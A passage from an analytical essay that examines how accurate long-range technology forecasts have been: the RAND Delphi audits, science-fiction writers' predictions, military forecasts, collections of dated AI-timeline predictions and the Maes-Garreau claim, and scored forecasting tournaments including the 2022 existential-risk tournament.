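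RAND's figure looks dreadful partly because of the way the panels' answers became forecasts. One item in the audit has reliable weather forecasts coming into use between 1972 and 1988. That range apparently runs from the lower to the upper quartile of the panel's estimates, so it covers only the middle half of them. Gordon and Helmer never offered it as a period that would almost certainly contain the event. Even a panel with excellent judgement would have seen many events fall outside such ranges.

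Other forecasts were hard to judge because they seemed to describe things that already existed. RAND's panel expected the military to be using a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942. It also expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although vaccines against particular diseases had existed for decades. The analysts supposed that they must be misreading such forecasts, and recorded that these verdicts had needed more interpretation than usual.

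Mullins also reports that the 19 expert-forecast events that had happened by the time of the audit occurred about six years earlier than predicted, on average. This average leaves out the events that had not yet happened, some of them more than thirty years late, so it doesn't show that the experts were too cautious overall.

The figures for expert panels don't support the audit's finding that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess. Mullins put the success rate of guessing at 21 per cent, assuming that forecasts look between 1 and 36 years ahead and that events can fall anywhere in a 59-year span. After a few outliers were removed, all of them failures, the experts had succeeded in 10 cases out of 58, or 17 per cent. The statistical test showed only that this shortfall could be bad luck, which is no evidence that the experts did better than guessing. Forecasts based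 on numerical trends succeeded 49 per cent of the time, far above the guessing rate. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the audit, wrote in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he did not find its model of guessing convincing.

Even the advantage of trends over experts is weaker than it looks. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so comparing the methods is nearly the same as comparing one unusually speculative document with three more sober ones. Success rates also differed by subject. Fifty-six of the 135 forecasts about population succeeded, but only 17 of the 91 about the economy did.

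Mullins found that accuracy varied little with how far ahead forecasts reached, with success rates of 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. This is probably partly due to the scoring rule, which allows a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an eighteen-year window for a thirty-year forecast.

### Three novelists and the US Army

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to grade a different group of forecasters, the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, on predictions from their non-fiction. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics had replied that past thinkers were bad at predicting so far ahead. To test that reply, he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous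 for predicting it correctly.

Karnofsky gives the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions with software and by hand. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. It also rated how hard each prediction had been, from things people already knew to things no existing trend pointed towards. The counts below cover predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

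| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous cases | Hit rate if they count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov did best on quality. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation. That same year, RAND's experts predicted that people would land there by 2000. Asimov also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did worst, especially on the difficult predictions, where he got one right and sixteen wrong. Many of his correct predictions were nearly safe bets, such as that there would be no time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and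 in another that they would have conquered it.

Karnofsky concluded that the record was "fine". Arb's own summary in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech 2022) was that the predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky reasoned that these were casual remarks by professional entertainers, and that if such people can be right nearly half the time about non-obvious developments, forecasters who work hard at the question are worth listening to. He took a similar view of Albright's result, agreeing that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident but arguing that overconfident forecasters can still have something useful to say.

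That distinction is a good one, and it fits the evidence on Kahn and Wiener, whose correct predictions about computing were useful even though their confidence was wrong. Karnofsky's conclusion that the futurists' record was "fine" is less well supported. His percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, even though a near miss is a wrong prediction. Among Asimov's difficult, dated predictions about technology, five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous or near misses, so his success rate is 83 per cent if those four are left out and 50 per cent if they count as failures. Karnofsky concedes that he had no numerical benchmark for "fine" and that others might read the same list differently. He also had a stake in the answer, since a favourable verdict on old futurists makes it easier to take seriously the AI forecasts he was defending. He does link to the full set of predictions,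 and Arb offered readers five dollars for each entry they got it to correct.

The most favourable audit concerns forecasts of weapons. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for works from the 1990s that described war in 2020. They chose five, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer, and drew 81 forecasts from them. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to whoever knew the subject best. The average score was 0.76.

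Kott and Perconti used generous scoring rules. They counted a technology as available if anyone in the developed world had built a system and qualified it through tests, had put it on sale or was using it experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. This was sensible because adoption depends on wars and budgets as well as on technology, but it makes it much easier for a forecast to count as correct. They also left out forecasts that were too vague to assess and removed the original caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Removing caveats could hurt a cautious forecaster, so they declined to rank the five sources.

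Their list also contains near-opposites. One forecast is that an electromagnetic gun will operate on an aircraft, and another is that such guns will not be available on ground or air platforms. Pooling forecasts from authors who disagree ensures that a few will be right whatever happens. Heinlein did the same on his own with conflicting forecasts about the common cold.

Still, one result agrees closely with Albright's. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had suggested that people in 1967 could see computers becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, a trend they could follow. This is probably the audits' most dependable finding, because two sets of judges reached it by assessing two generations of forecasters.

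Kott and Perconti also describe a small study of a Delphi exercise on mental health care. In 1981 the participants predicted that nine developments would occur within thirty years and that nine others would not. In 2011, thirteen of the eighteen predictions (72 per cent) proved right. Guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is only modest evidence of skill.

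### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the gap between 18 per cent for RAND and 76 per cent for the military writers comes from differences in the scoring rules. If someone in 1970 had forecast a new kind of machine for the year 2000 and it had arrived in 1980, Albright's judges could have passed the forecast, because they were asking whether the machine had appeared by the end of the century. Mullins would have failed it, because the machine arrived eleven years before the permitted window opened. If the machine had arrived in 2005, Mullins would have passed the forecast and Albright's judges would have failed it. If an engineer had built one that passed its tests in 1999 but nobody ever bought it, the forecast would have earned full marks under Kott and Perconti's rules.

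An audit's results also depend on which forecasts it grades. Every audit starts by discarding statements that nobody could check, which can remove a large share of them. Mullins's team kept nearly all of the forecasts they had extracted but could settle only 57 per cent of them. It is hard to say whether leaving out vague forecasts raises or lowers measured accuracy, since they might have counted as hits or misses if they had been more precise. Muehlhauser's example is the RAND panel's "central data storage facility with wide access", which might have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions.

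All of these audits check only the predictions that were made, so a forecaster could score 100 per cent in any of them and still have missed the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, because an army that fails to foresee a critical weapon may suffer as badly as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes.

The difficulty of the predictions matters most, and it is the hardest thing to measure. A hit rate of 45 per cent would be excellent for a list of inventions that contemporaries thought absurd, but poor for a list of things already in the laboratory. Arb tried to account for this by rating difficulty, but its graders did so half a century later, when they knew which predictions had come true. Hindsight can easily make a correct prediction seem obvious, or brilliant. A baseline recorded at the time of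 the forecast would have helped, but almost none of the postwar futurists left one, and no later audit can make up for its absence.

### Did futurology suffer because nobody kept score?

Postwar futurists did little checking of their forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies, and nobody paid by the same funders, had ever gone back to test them. Helmer's early comparison of some Delphi forecasts with events and RAND's short article are partial exceptions. This doesn't show that the lack of checking caused whatever loss of public trust the field suffered.

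Some of the criticism came too early to depend on outcomes. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), published by RAND itself, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Sackman judged the method by the standards of social science, such as how researchers chose their experts and designed their questions. When he wrote, most of the dates in the 1964 study were still years away. Checking every forecast would not have answered his complaint about how experts were chosen, although good results might have made people care less about it.

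Inaccurate forecasts also damaged the field's reputation, even without a system for scoring them. Helmer blamed them for the disenchantment he noticed in 1977. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), the futurist Andy Hines complained that reporters collect failures such as flying cars and the paperless office and make fun of them, so new clients arrive doubting whether it is worth looking far ahead. People outside the field were thus checking its forecasts all along, but unsystematically and with a preference for ridiculous failures. Hines admits that futurists often had no credible answer when clients asked about accuracy. Those who had kept complete records could have replied with a success rate.

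Hines is frank about why they had none. Futurists tell clients that a forecast is there to stimulate thought, and they offer several possibilities without backing any of them. Many forecasts belong to the client and stay confidential. Changing conditions make old forecasts obsolete, so there is little incentive to revisit them. Clients also act, or fail to act, while a forecast is new, so its eventual accuracy seems irrelevant. That last reason is close to Iklé's defence of the unverified prediction, but Hines is describing a business, for which the reason is also convenient.

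Hines then graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had made in the 1990s. He found 71 of them, or 66 per cent, "on track", 24 in need of a boost, eight coming soon and four already happening. Edward Cornish, long-time editor of the magazine *The Futurist*, had earlier scored 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue and counted 23 hits, or 68 per cent. Hines compared the two percentages and took them as a sign that futurists are more accurate than people think.

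They don't measure the same thing, however, because Cornish was counting events that had happened, while "on track" is itself a forecast. Hines could be very lenient in applying it. One of the 107 forecasts was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66 per cent of its 1990 level. Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he marked it on track because public attitudes seemed to be changing. When he asked other professional futurists to grade the same list on a five-point scale, they gave it an average of 3.42 and he gave it 4.05. He supposed they would have raised their marks if he had had time to explain his reasoning. So even a futurist who goes back to his forecasts may learn rather little if he marks them himself and responds to each doubt by giving the forecast more time.

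There is little evidence that futurists lost sponsors because their forecasts went unscored. When the Hudson Institute turned to social questions as military money shrank, its forecasts for 2000 could not yet have failed. Later, eighteen large organisations still paid for the three-year project behind Hines's forecasts, and they insisted on a best guess about 2025 although the futurists would have preferred to offer a range. Such clients may have distrusted futurists in general and still found a particular study useful. Sponsors seem to have based their spending more on their current needs than on the accuracy of forecasts.

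Without regular checks on its forecasts, the field lost a chance to improve. In *Futures research* (1989), Gordon recalled that when he and Helmer were working on the RAND study in 1963, he had hoped for a profession with standards of excellence and a way of accumulating knowledge, better forecasting tools, a clearer understanding of the limits of knowledge about the future, and a wider awareness that present actions shape it. Looking back, he thought most of these ideas naive. A profession can hardly accumulate knowledge about forecasting without checking its forecasts, though it can still make people more aware of the future. Regular checks through the 1970s and 1980s might have shown futurists that their forecasts were more reliable for computers than for medicine or the economy, and that events they called very likely happened about half the time. This might not have rescued their reputation,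 because a consultant who published a Brier score of 0.45 might have lost clients much sooner than one who published nothing.

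## Collections of dated AI predictions and the Maes-Garreau claim

While RAND and the Hudson Institute were forecasting the year 2000, the founders of artificial intelligence were publishing predictions of when machines would think as well as people. Researchers have since collected these predictions along with later ones and searched them for patterns, because they could not grade them as Albright's judges graded Kahn and Wiener's. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of its date is either wrong or still open.

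### What the early researchers said

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks misreports this well-known estimate, giving the machine a 70 per cent chance of fooling a person, when Turing's wording implies about 30 per cent.

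The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, has a worse reputation than it deserves. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues wanted ten men to spend two months on getting machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems over the summer, and they gave no date for a machine as capable as a person. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the proposal's predictions "very wrong" and add that nobody had yet accomplished the tasks, a judgement that language models have since made out of date.

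In a separate study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the famous quotations to their sources. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. His most quoted line, from 1960, is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This only partly excuses Simon, who still wrote that machines would be able to do those jobs. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people could keep jobs that machines were also able to do.

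The mathematician I. J. Good made several dated predictions about AI. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" more probable than not before 2000, and in 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years. The predictions described slightly different achievements, but the expected date was about 20 years away in 1959 and about 24 years away in 1970.

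Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, Brad Darrach attributed a much more extravagant prediction to him, that a machine with average human intelligence would arrive "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation made up. Darrach also made other errors, calling Turing "Ronald" and imagining the robot Shakey exploring the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. It would be unfair to count the quotation in Minsky's record. Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but this is hard to confirm too, because Muehlhauser found no source for any such remark before 1977.

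Other scientists were less hopeful. When Minsky offered at a 1961 panel to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?", and asked whether he would live that long. When Donald Michie polled more than sixty British and American computer scientists in 1972, 42 per cent expected machines to take more than fifty years to reach adult human level.

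### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to go beyond anecdotes like these. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many of the predictions were philosophical claims or warnings, and only 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

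Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50 per cent chance if the forecaster named one, and the median expert's date for a poll. He did not adjust dates for somewhat weaker or stronger kinds of AI, reasoning that there were few of either and roughly equal numbers of each. He had to use his judgement to interpret some phrases. For example, "within thirty years", said in 1970, becomes 2000 if it is read as a deadline and 1985 if it is read as a range.

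The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A popular explanation for this clustering is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to embarrass him during his career. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering among experts "weak evidence" of a preference for that range.

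Armstrong and Sotala put more weight on a comparison between experts and non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions, and the two sets of dates looked almost identical overall. They concluded that experts added nothing, and repeated the claim in their 2014 article.

The comparison rested on a mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column labelled "expert authority", which described how a person had reached a prediction, and exactly 62 entries were marked in it. The label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition as well as outsiders who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who built a model or gave an argument was counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Good and two others were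 counted in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert.

Both men accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, said he was embarrassed, but pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He maintained that there were still other reasons to doubt the experts: they disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and people rarely develop expertise at a task that gives them no feedback.

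Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the work people did. "AGI researchers" are those working specifically on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

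The groups are tiny, and the 13 per cent in the "others" row is probably one person, but the groups still look different. The specialists did not necessarily know more. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* offers another explanation, that people are more likely to enter a field, especially one devoted to AGI, if they already expect it to succeed soon. Even similar dates would not have shown that experts were no more accurate, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. Two groups can produce the same spread of dates for different reasons, and nobody yet knew the right answer.

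### Always twenty years away?

The bunching seems to confirm an old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. AI Impacts, the research group Grace belongs to, cleaned the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that were not really about general AI, and adding some missing predictions, which left 65. Predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times. All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64.

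Armstrong and Sotala also found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The waiting times in these predictions resembled those in the whole collection, so they inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the 1980 predictions have failed, along with two-thirds of those from 1990 and one-third of those from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waiting times than the rest even when forecasters never change their habits. If the two sets have similar waiting times, the later forecasters' habits probably differ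 from those of the earlier ones.

Forecasters who keep predicting the same wait are not necessarily irrational either. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited, will always give it even odds of arriving within the next twenty years. The joke that AI is always twenty years away still has some force against this forecaster, who in 1956 would have put the chance of sixty years without success at only one in eight.

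The predictions in this cluster also look more plausible now than Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion implied. The median date in their original dataset was 2030, the same year named by anyone who said "twenty years" in 2010. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion. Resemblance to earlier failed predictions was therefore a poor reason to dismiss the "twenty years" prediction made in 2010.

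### The Maes-Garreau claim

Pierce wanted to know whether he would live to see Minsky's bets settled. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suspected that some of her colleagues were too ready to predict that they would live to see their own hopes fulfilled. They hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she compared the dates they had predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the years matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

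Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, turned her suspicion into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), a post on his site The Technium. He named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date a prediction could come true while the person who made it is still alive, and Kelly put it one year before the end of that person's life expectancy. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point".

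This wording is weaker than what Maes reported. She found that predicted dates clustered near the end of the forecaster's life, whereas Kelly's law requires only that they fall before it. For a forecaster who was 40 in 2007 and could expect to live to 80, only a date close to 2046 would match Maes's finding, but any date from 2007 to 2046 would satisfy Kelly's law.

Kelly's evidence barely supports even the weak version of the Maes-Garreau claim. He collected predictions of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI would make the future unimaginable. Half of the forecasters, rather than "most", expected it within their lifetimes, even though he assumed that they would all live to 100.

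The strong version of the claim fits larger collections of predictions poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17 per cent would be that close to it.

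AI Impacts compared forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, a 30-year-old should expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, giving a correlation close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. With at most 65 predictions, a true correlation as strong as about −0.25 could produce this result by chance, so a slight tendency might still exist, but not one strong enough to call a law.

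The same test does not refute the weak version. If everyone between 20 and 60 predicted AI in twenty years, age and predicted waiting time would be uncorrelated, yet nearly everyone would expect to live to see it. But they would also expect this if they had weighed the evidence honestly and concluded that twenty years was about right, so a date within the forecaster's lifetime is very weak evidence of wishful thinking.

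The collection may also cover the wrong kind of prediction. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that the supposed motive is a wish to avoid death, which mind uploading might satisfy but human-level AI alone would not. Kelly's law is also about favourable predictions, and someone who expects AI to be a catastrophe has no obvious reason to want it sooner. A more direct test would check whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

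### Who gets into a collection

These patterns come from the predictions that collectors found, which are an unrepresentative sample of what people believed. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to be published. People tend to state opinions that they think will surprise others, and someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Collectors can add to this bias. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original dataset included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

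AI Impacts tried to measure the effect by comparing public statements with surveys, which people answer even if they have nothing exciting to say. In about half of the surveys, respondents gave later dates than similar people had given in public, and in the rest the dates were roughly the same. AI Impacts estimated the bias at less than a decade, but this figure is rough because it depends on matching small, loosely defined groups.

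The sample was also socially narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned dataset came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, which had also commissioned the search. Searchers with friends in machine learning might have found quite different predictions.

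The timelines leave out claims without a date. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser considers his expectations reasonable in hindsight, but a chart of predicted years cannot include them. The charts also leave out people who thought AI impossible, so they make past opinion look more hopeful than it was.

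Even the dated predictions seldom came with probabilities, so nobody could score them, and Armstrong recorded each one as a single year, discarding any range the forecaster had given. AI Impacts also removed repeat predictions made by the same person less than ten years apart. This stops people who predict often from dominating the averages, but it discards the record of how they changed their minds. Good's series of predictions is more revealing than any one of his dates. Some forecasters now publish such histories. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland lists median dates for AGI from himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. The list goes back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's median was 2070.

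### When every date is near

Predicted dates have moved much closer since Armstrong and Sotala's study. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists public predictions of 2027 to 2029 from Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2029 from Elon Musk and 2030 to 2035 from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

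It has also become pointless to ask whether a forecaster expects to live to see AGI. Anyone under about 70 in 2026 can reasonably hope to reach 2035. Forecasters who fear death and forecasters who have only studied the evidence will both give dates within their lifetimes, so the weak version of the law can't be used to distinguish them. The strong version fails for most forecasters, because a 40-year-old who wanted AI to arrive just in time would say about 2065, and only people in their seventies would choose 2030 for that reason. Comparing forecasters' ages with their predicted waiting times won't help much either, because when nearly everyone says three to ten years, a few unusual answers can determine the correlation.

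Some AI predictions still fall beyond the predictor's expected lifetime, but this depends on the question asked. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A 40-year-old who gave both answers would expect to live to see the first but to die about fifty years before the second. A collector of predictions could therefore use the same person as evidence for or against Kelly's law.

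## Forecasting tournaments with scored probabilities

A forecasting tournament requires every entrant to give probabilities, which few of the people who predicted a date for human-level AI did. The organisers write questions, each with a date and written criteria for the answer, put the same list to every entrant, and apply a scoring rule to the forecasts once the answers are known. Psychologists and intelligence officials developed the format with questions about politics and war before anyone used it for AI.

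### From political experts to superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock started collecting probabilities from political experts in the 1980s. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 they had made more than 80,000 forecasts. For a typical question, they gave the probabilities that some quantity, such as a country's defence spending, would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did about as well as someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and worse than simple rules that extended the recent trend. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything by one big theory. Fame didn't improve accuracy, and the experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than the rest.

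Tetlock promised the experts anonymity so that fear of embarrassment would not affect their answers. He checked a profession's forecasts far more thoroughly than anyone had checked RAND's, but because the experts were anonymous, no pundit could lose a column or a client over the results.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament with about 500 questions on world affairs, such as whether a leader would fall from power before a given date. Five research teams entered. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without brief training in probability. Its combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group by about 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, and IARPA then dropped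 the other teams.

After each year, the project gave the title of superforecaster to roughly the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers. About seven in ten stayed in the top group the following year, whereas most would have dropped out if they had only been lucky. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. It also cautions that superforecasters were selected by their results from a group of people who chose to enter, and that the questions they answered were narrow and carefully worded, unlike most of the problems that governments face.

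### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

Questions that resolve within months are of little use in debates about the next century. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed a new generation of tournaments that would keep strict scoring for short-term forecasts while looking for ways to advance long-term debates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, tried this between June and October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

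The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts again. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. They also rewarded persuasive arguments because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

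By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute published the results in September 2025 and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the four AI questions concerned the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

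| Observed outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result is the easiest to score, because one can treat it as a yes-or-no question about whether gold would come by 2025.

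| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Experts, 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 | 2.45 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

If the true chance had been 2.3 per cent, the superforecasters' expected Brier score would have been only 0.022. The experts also did far worse than a coin flip, though they had given the event nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Scoring only 2025 is a little harsh on both groups because that is the year the event happened. For the ends of 2022, 2023 and 2024, a low probability of gold was right and added almost nothing to the score. A full score for the date would include those years, but it would also add a penalty for each year after 2025 if a forecaster still doubted that gold would come by then.

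One surprise proves little, since events with a probability of 2.3 per cent should happen about once in 43 tries. It is harder to attribute all four outcomes to bad luck. They were linked, because better language models raised all the scores at once. But even if the four always occurred together, the superforecasters' figures implied a chance of at most one in 43 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures at most one in 12. If the outcomes had been independent, the chances would have been about one in 32,000 and one in 500.

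Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their advantage on AI came from knowing more about it, and how much from a general tendency to expect technology to advance.

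Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the participants' third percentile.

Individuals in both groups nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one forecasting no change and the other extending the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had lost to similar rules. The institute explains that the rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. This explanation is fair, but it also means that a good overall score in this tournament is weak evidence of how well someone would forecast in a fast-changing field.

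Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but not that it beat the trend. Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. If two people give an event chances of 20 and 60 per cent and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, but a forecast halfway between them scores 0.36. The gain shrinks when everyone errs in the same direction, and the median can't be higher than the highest forecast in the group. Pooling answers could not correct superforecasters who agreed that olympiad gold was far away.

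The tournament was much more accountable than RAND's 1964 study. It had dates, probabilities and written criteria, and three years later the organisers published a result that embarrassed the field's most admired forecasters. The consequences for those forecasters were small, however. They missed some prize money, and the institute reported their errors by group. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

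### AI systems enter the contests

AI systems now compete in these contests too. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the lead had gone. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, ranked a system built by the company Cassi AI first. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

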